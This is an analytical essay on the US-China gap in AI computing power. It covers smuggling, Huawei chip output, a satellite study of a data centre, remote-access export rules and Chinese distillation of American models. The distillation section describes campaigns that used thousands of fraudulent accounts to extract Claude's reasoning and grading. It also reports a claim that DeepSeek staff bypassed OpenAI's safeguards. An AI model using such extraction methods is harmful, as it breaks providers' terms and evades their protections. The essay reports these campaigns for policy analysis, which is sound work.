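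If smuggling had made the controls worthless, as some people conclude, Chinese buyers could get as many advanced chips as they wanted at about the price everyone else pays. In 2024, Grunewald and Fist found some support for that conclusion in reports suggesting that smuggled chips cost little more than in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's cases are evidence against it. Chips worth about $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million in one deal, and chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million in another. Epoch AI thinks a markup of 50% to 100% is possible in general.

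Chinese companies' lawful purchases are better evidence of how many banned chips reached China. Between 2024 and the April 2025 ban on H20s, they spent almost $18 billion on these chips, which together had the processing power of about 220,000 H100s. They therefore paid over $80,000 for the processing power of one H100, when a smuggled H100 cost about $50,000. The H20's fast memory partly justifies the higher price, because it makes the chip better for running models than this comparison suggests. Even so, companies probably wouldn't have bought so many weakened chips if they could easily have obtained all the H100s they needed. DeepSeek's founder also complained about the chip bans during this period.

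Rhodium Group forecasts that American compute in 2027 will be about six times what Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It forecasts a ratio of 12 if Washington stopped smuggling and unregulated renting and also withdrew its licences for the H200. The second figure combines all three measures, so we can't tell how much of the increase would come from stopping smuggling. Some of the American lead also comes from spending far more money, and would exist without any controls. Still, a sixfold lead despite smuggling and unregulated renting suggests that smuggling has not cancelled out the controls.

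The claim that smuggling made the controls worthless is therefore wrong in general, but it is right if the controls were meant to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese army altogether. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, is far more than enough to defeat that purpose, since military users need only a small fraction of what the commercial market does.

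## How much computing power China has

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without explaining where its processor came from. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean denser, more capable chips. American officials had written the 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese factories from making 14-nanometre chips or better.

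The chip surprised Washington more than it should have. TechInsights had found a similar SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine the year before, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had produced its first 7-nanometre chips without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China can't buy. Three weeks after the phone went on sale, Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Taking a phone apart shows that a factory can make a chip but not how many it makes, and most of the dispute about China's compute since then has been over quantity.

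### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026, is the fullest public attempt to count every chip that Chinese companies own or can rent. Its total is 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips imported lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
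| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Lawful imports are the best-known part of China's computing power, and almost half of their processing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s. This count ends before the licensed H200 sales of 2026, but adding them would change little. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in its third quarter, which would be only 120,000 chips even at a price as low as $20,000 each.

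Epoch AI credits the smuggling figure to Zakaria. ChinaTalk's article discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so it can't date from April 2025 as Epoch AI says, and its figure for 2025 was not a forecast. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) made a higher claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, that is equivalent to over a million H100s.

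ChinaTalk's interval for the total is flawed because its low end is the sum of the four low figures and its high end is the sum of the four high ones, as though all four estimates would be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% interval would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million. However, the author was confident only that the total was right within a factor of ten, and recalculating the interval can't reduce that uncertainty.

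Nick Corvino, a colleague at ChinaTalk, also arrived at about 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need for training and for serving their users. The two compared results only after finishing, but with ranges this wide, some of the agreement must be luck. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, or half as much if they were counting 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three lines.

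Adding the lines together can count the same chip twice. A chip that a Singaporean company buys may be rented to Chinese customers in Malaysia or smuggled into China, and while its location is unknown, as with Megaspeed's missing chips, an analyst could put it on either line. Comparisons between countries can also double-count rented chips, because a chip that an American cloud company owns and a Chinese company rents belongs in both countries' totals. Stockpiled parts can be counted twice too, because Huawei's store of foreign processor dies and memory, described below, has mostly gone into chips already in the table.

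### Made, installed and usable

Chips add no computing power until they are installed, which Epoch AI assumes happens about four months after they leave the factory. Once installed, they may perform worse than their specifications suggest. Huawei's own figures imply that its Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's processing power, but DeepSeek's researchers measured 60%, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. So 100,000 of these chips equal about 76,000 H100e by Huawei's figures and perhaps 60,000 in use. ChinaTalk also didn't subtract chips that have burned out.

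Weak chips and software hamper training a large model more than running one. During training, tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and many sit idle if the software or the links between them are slow. Serving a user takes far fewer chips at a time. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

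Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. In September 2025, DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. In December 2026, it said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling "substantial" live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" is vague, but serving paying customers is a harder test of the chips than a demonstration.

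It is less clear whether Chinese companies can now train a leading model on Chinese chips alone. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines an untested claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, the R2 failure is no longer a good guide to what Huawei and its rivals can do.

### Two hundred thousand chips

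Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-made chips by ChinaTalk's count, so the debate over domestic production is largely about Huawei. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He added that China was catching up quickly and warned against a "false sense of security". Bloomberg Law's headline, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), mentions the limit on Huawei's output but not China's progress or Kessler's warning.

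Nearly every later estimate was higher.

| Who | Published | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

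Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the SemiAnalysis figure in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, where they also counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024. If that is right, Huawei made more than twice Kessler's number of 200,000 in the year before he testified. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

McGuire seems to have misread SemiAnalysis's estimates. He wrote that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and counted only chips using memory made in China. McGuire also described his high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. His high case for 2025 was therefore close to what later became the standard estimate.

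Kessler's figure of 200,000 evidently referred to finished chips, because his testimony also predicted where they would be delivered, and people understood him that way. He did speak of production capacity, and the figure would be defensible if he meant only what Huawei could make without foreign parts, because many of the dies in the 2025 chips came from Taiwan.

The available evidence suggests that his estimate was off by a factor of about four. Huawei hasn't published a count, and Epoch AI's figures rely partly on SemiAnalysis's data, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Satellite evidence from Inner Mongolia, discussed below, also counts against his estimate, because it suggests that a single Huawei site holds more than 110,000 Ascend chips.

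McGuire's error mattered less for the comparison with the United States. He calculated that 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 would give Huawei about 5% of Nvidia's output of computing power that year. With 200,000, it would have had a little over 1%. Either figure supports his conclusion that Huawei was nowhere near Nvidia.

Other claims overstated China's computing power. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American curbs on compute, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. Earlier that year, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that a Huawei system delivered almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's best rack. It did so by linking 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But Huawei's entire chip production for 2025 would have filled only about 2,100 such systems, too few to end China's compute shortage.

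### Dies, yield and memory

An AI chip has one or more logic dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and supply it fast enough to keep the dies running. A shortage of either dies or HBM limits how many chips a company can finish.

SMIC can make the logic dies, but many are defective. Defects land roughly at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. If D were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26% of those dies would work, and a standard wafer would yield about 28 good ones. With dies of 400 square millimetres, 45% would work, and a wafer would yield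 79. Huawei chose that smaller size for the two dies in its next chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, because it could no longer count on dies from TSMC.

By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million foreign-made dies through intermediaries, in breach of export controls. Since a 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one, the stockpile was enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. This explains how Huawei could make so many Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC was still struggling. Huawei's output was higher than Chinese factories alone could have supported, so estimating their capacity from it would have given too high a figure.

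The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also came from abroad. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, but they didn't take full effect until 31 December, and Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues put China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Some suppliers later got around the ban by mounting HBM on non-working chips and exporting those.

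In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of the year and make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce HBM, and Patel and colleagues dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models.

Huawei used the slower memory anyway. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 includes 750,000 of a version of the 950 that probably doesn't use HBM. Huawei designed this version for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but not much memory speed. Another 430,000 are 910Cs made with leftover and smuggled foreign memory, 80,000 are 950s with smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

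Patel and colleagues were therefore nearly right about Chinese memory but wrong about the number of chips, because they underestimated how far Huawei would redesign its products around the shortage. Their warning still applies to the chips' processing power. The 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, and less than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI's figures show Huawei's chip count rising by almost 90% in 2026, but total processing power growing by only about 60%, to the equivalent of 880,000 H100s.

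In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate Nvidia's output for the year at about 23 million H100 equivalents, 25 times as much compute as Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

The stockpile of foreign memory runs out in 2026. After that, Huawei depends on CXMT, slower memory and smuggling. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would produce the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI also considered a deliberately extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers can provide. That memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. This worst-case estimate is useful because it shows that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia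 even with an implausibly large amount of smuggling.

Estimates for 2030 are less certain. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, more than ten times its 2026 output. Nvidia's output would by then be well above its 2028 level of nearly 100 million. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed, which matters more than arithmetic for much of the work of running models. By that measure, and using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output reaches about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

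### Horinger

Satellite images provide a partial check on estimates of China's computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses images of roofs to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and type of cooling units show roughly how much power a building can use. Buildings in one part of the campus had so few cooling units that they probably hold no AI chips. Four other buildings had dense rows of cooling units, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye took vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fans as signs that a building was running, and concluded that three of the four were.

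The estimate for Horinger assumes that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gives 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which are together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or 3% to 12% across the interval.

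Colossus 2 alone comes to about 1.1 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese-made chips. But the 7% figure compares only two sites, and Chinese owners have spread their chips over many places. Horinger holds only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The figure does show how much computing power China has gathered in one place, which matters for training a very large model. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

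A search of overhead imagery could have missed a data center. The method also has trouble with chips that an owner hasn't switched on, and it can't identify the make of a chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028, and mentions an unconfirmed report that the site could grow to 50 buildings.

China has plenty of electricity for the site, but Huawei can't make enough chips, and the ones it makes do less work per watt.

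### Renting abroad

The largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's account, remote use of chips in data centres abroad, is also the least certain. A Chinese company can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia's best chips there, and download the result without any chip entering China. This was generally lawful until November 2026, because the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't treat cloud computing as an export. In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, a response to a Wall Street Journal investigation of the Malaysian data centres, Parekh (2026) pointed out that most of what the investigation described was a system the US government had chosen.

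According to Quartz (2026), the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 that Chinese companies also needed licences to buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries, and had needed them since 2023.

ChinaTalk added up known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied the sum to account for undiscovered ones. When asked, none of the four big American cloud providers would say what share of their compute serves Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all of China's computing power. Quoted without the rest of the range, it would be a worst-case estimate, though nobody can rule it out from public information.

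ChinaTalk played down the importance of these chips, arguing that the signal delay between China and Southeast Asia makes them unsuitable for large-scale training. That looks wrong, because training mainly requires fast links between the chips, which they have inside the data centre. A reader made the same objection in the comments and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. If so, rented chips may be the most useful ones Chinese laboratories have for training, since they include Nvidia's latest and come with working software.

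*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to chips. The bill had not become law by early December. The bureau's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts remote access by requiring a licence for the chip. The requirement applies to anyone who knows that the data centre receiving the chip will supply a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies.

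"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. The unit multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A company under the threshold could still repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, but it would take about five months on 760 chips instead of two on 2,048. The largest models need far more chips, and an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a big cluster among several buildings, because the bureau adds together data centres that work as one unit.

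Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies. The bureau also tightened the checks that foreign factories must make before producing advanced chips for Chinese designers. Weaknesses in those checks had allowed Huawei to get its TSMC dies.

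The rule still has large gaps. Officials will consider licences case by case, so how much it restricts depends on decisions they haven't made yet. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could keep many chips under that exemption, and an inspector would have to find out what the chips were really used for. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so lawsuits will probably follow.

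### The total gap and Rhodium's scenarios

The size of the American lead depends on whether rented chips count as Chinese. Patel and colleagues put the US share of the world's deployed AI compute at more than 70% in late 2025, and ChinaTalk used a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents. Together, those figures give the United States about 14 million, which is five times what Chinese companies could use and nearly eight times what was physically in China. Both ratios are rough.

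RAND's spring 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but described the US lead in total compute as the real American advantage. Chinese models did not stay level with American ones on Epoch AI's scores, while the United States kept its compute lead.

Rhodium Group projected China's computing power to 2030 under two American policies, counting chips that Chinese companies rent as Chinese. Under the transactional policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the United States enforces the remote-access rule and ends both smuggling and the H200 licences. Rhodium modelled each policy with slow and fast expansion by Chinese chipmakers.

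| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Lead in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The ratios are easier to compare as quantities. If American compute in 2030 is assumed to be the same under both policies and set at 100 units, Chinese firms have 20 or 33 units under the transactional policy and 6 or 20 under the strict one. The higher figure in each pair assumes fast growth in Chinese chipmaking. That growth adds 13 or 14 units, and so does choosing the transactional policy over the strict one. On Rhodium's numbers, American policy and Chinese chipmaking therefore affect China's compute in 2030 about equally, which is hard to see in headlines about an American lead of 17 or 3 times.

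Strict enforcement takes effect almost at once, while new memory factories take years. If Epoch AI is right that the supply of Chinese-made HBM will still limit Huawei to about a million H100e a year in 2028, the fast-growth version can only come true in the last two years of the decade.

The strict scenario assumes that the government enforces all three measures well, but so far it has not done this with smuggling. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios.

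### The same growth, two policies

Both supporters and opponents of tighter export controls cite Huawei's progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. McGuire reports that Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025 partly out of concern that Huawei was a serious competitor. Kessler, by contrast, cited China's heavy investment as a reason for vigilance. Patel and colleagues wanted the US government to blacklist CXMT and stop memory from reaching China because SMIC was about to make enough dies for millions of Ascends.

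McGuire instead cited Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls were working. He warned that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Far fewer arrived, partly because Beijing restricted the imports. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. This weakens the argument that Huawei would soon take Nvidia's foreign customers.

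Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls produce fast Chinese growth and a transactional policy produces slow growth. Rhodium's table then implies a fivefold American lead in 2030 under either policy. The strict policy's only gain would be a larger lead before 2030, and American companies would have lost the sales. If Chinese growth instead doesn't depend much on American policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether that growth is fast or slow.

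People also disagree about how much the lead in the meantime is worth. Anthropic and many hawks think AI that builds its own successors may arrive soon and give whoever is ahead a decisive advantage, so the 2027 column matters most to them. Huang expects such AI to be one more step in a gradual process, which would make 2030 and later years at least as important.

Chinese officials restricted imports of the H20 and later made H200 purchases wait for their approval, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. McGuire thinks the H20 restriction was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But Beijing stayed cautious after Washington offered the better chips, which suggests it intends to build its own industry regardless of what the US is willing to sell.

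## How much of China's progress comes from copying American models

Chinese companies can use perhaps a fifth as much computing power as American ones, yet their best models have stayed within months of the American frontier. Many American officials attribute this to copying. They accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to American models and training their own models on the answers. There is good evidence that this happened on a large scale. That evidence doesn't settle whether distillation accounts for most of China's progress, though people often treat it as if it does.

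### What a model can learn from another's outputs

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described "knowledge distillation", in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give 90% to Canberra and 8% to Sydney, and the student learns from both numbers. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the words it produces, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, in which the developer collects a stronger model's text and trains a weaker model to predict it.

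Distillers can collect more than a model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which turns the answer into a worked example. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A student model can then attempt tasks by itself and learn from the grades, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Some distillers mainly want the questions, because this kind of training needs tens of thousands of different tasks.

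Distillation doesn't give the student model the teacher's parameters, network design or training code, and the student has to be fairly capable already. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba had already trained that model at great expense, and the examples added a skill to it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes this case and notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

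Distillation isn't in itself illegal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American developers also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. This was lawful because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. A Chinese company that distils Claude is therefore breaking a contract, and usually hiding its identity and location. As of June 2026, American export controls didn't cover the practice (Osmonbekov 2026).

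Stealing a model's weights would be much more serious, because the thief would have the whole model without having to train anything. Stealing trade secrets is different again. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts for taking more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working as a Chinese start-up's chief technology officer. Those files were not available through Google's chatbot. Politicians often call all three "theft". But in a 2026 report that describes the Google case, the House Select Committee on the CCP explained that it was using "steal" broadly, to cover both plainly unlawful conduct and conduct exploiting "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

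### The accounts and the exchanges

The accusations began with DeepSeek. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI later told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's reasoning had structures and phrases consistent with those of OpenAI's models.

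DeepSeek's resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying by itself. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on it will pick up some of ChatGPT's habits. DeepSeek gave roughly this explanation to the referees of its *Nature* paper, and denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party nevertheless found it "highly likely" in April 2025 that DeepSeek had used "unlawful" distillation, HSToday reported. A year later the committee described the same finding more carefully, as "adversarial or unauthorized" distillation that violated American companies' terms of service.

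Anthropic published numbers in February 2026. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to The Standard. In the table, an exchange is one prompt and Claude's reply.

| Accused company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
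| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| These three together | February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic dated the Alibaba campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. The campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. Patterns across accounts had revealed the earlier campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar prompts at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

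OpenAI reported the same month that most of the distillation it objected to seemed to come from China. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning, but said such attempts weren't limited to China.

These companies compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic has a particular interest, because it supports export controls on Chinese rivals that undercut it on price. But the accusation could also hurt Anthropic. In June it was heading for a stock market listing, and Osmonbekov's article raised the question of whether a company has a defensible lead if others can copy its abilities through fake accounts. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented the accusation, but the counts could still be wrong, because the proxy services that Chinese laboratories use mix distillation with other customers' requests,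 and a laboratory's staff may just be using Claude to write code.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on American companies. The Select Committee found a Chinese reseller of access to American models, CloseAI, that advertised "model distillation training" and served Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In several cases the researchers named the American models. The claim that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale has held up, even if some of the exact counts are wrong.

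### From "part of the reason" to "the core"

American claims about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation became stronger during 2026. In February Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

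They inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference doesn't work, because scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. Billions of tokens is also a small amount. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, and ten billion is less than 0.1% of that. Distillation may still have been important, because developers use most of their data to teach a model language and general knowledge, and a small set of good examples near the end of training can change its behaviour a great deal. V3's final tuning took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours.

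Comparing the companies doesn't support the agencies' conclusion any better. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but Moonshot had only about a quarter as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax, and DeepSeek had about 1% as many as MiniMax. However, these counts include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI.

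The advisory also contains an error that matters for the history of R1. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, after the period the agencies give. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one they call "GPT-4 Mini" were available before January 2025. The agencies may have had DeepSeek's later updates of V3 and R1 in mind. In that case, most of their list doesn't help explain how DeepSeek made the models that shocked Washington. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, among Moonshot's sources.

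Two congressional reports seemed to confirm the advisory in November, but one of them dated from April 2026. ChinaTechNews presented that report, the Select Committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, as "a new investigation" on 17 November, in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The latest events the report describes are from April, when the committee also held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chipmaking equipment, memory, access to American chips and stolen model capabilities. It did not say how well China would do if it lost only the stolen model capabilities.

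The second report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) dates its release to 20 November. The report's third finding was that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The two chairmen named the September advisory, classified briefings and consultations with leading AI developers among their sources.

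The Select Committee helped write both House reports. The first cites the February disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the second draws on the advisory, so the disclosures, the reports and the advisory are not four independent confirmations. The classified briefings may have contained better evidence, but the public can't judge that.

### Whether copying explains most of the progress

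On 17 November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Who is right depends on how far behind Chinese models would be if their developers had never trained on the outputs of American models. Kimi K3 was about 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's scale. Distillation was a minor help if Kimi K3 would otherwise have been five months behind, but the official is right if it would have been 14 months behind. Nobody has published an estimate of this, and the official gave Reuters no figure.

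DeepSeek's R1 paper reports the closest thing to a direct experiment. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned by reinforcement learning alone, trying problems and getting rewards for correct answers. The other learned from worked examples written by R1, a method called distillation that needs much less computing. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%. This is strong evidence that learning from a stronger model can save a smaller one a lot of training.

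But the teacher in that experiment was Chinese and the student was far smaller, so the result doesn't show how much a leading Chinese model gains from a slightly better American one. DeepSeek concluded that moving beyond the existing frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its experimental R1-Zero also learned to reason from rewards alone, without worked examples from any teacher. If DeepSeek described that experiment accurately, it knew how to build a reasoning model without copying OpenAI's reasoning, even if it took other things from OpenAI.

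At the committee's April hearing, Chan called the distillation campaigns serious and wanted them stopped, but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to inventions that Chinese laboratories have published. DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot designed another that handles texts of up to a million tokens with much less memory. These examples are persuasive because distillation relies on a model's answers, which don't reveal the design of its network.

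Another of Chan's arguments is weaker. He noted that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The figure comes from a Carnegie study of whether top Chinese researchers had stayed in the United States, where many of them work. It shows that China produces a great deal of talent, but it is much weaker evidence of how original laboratories in China are.

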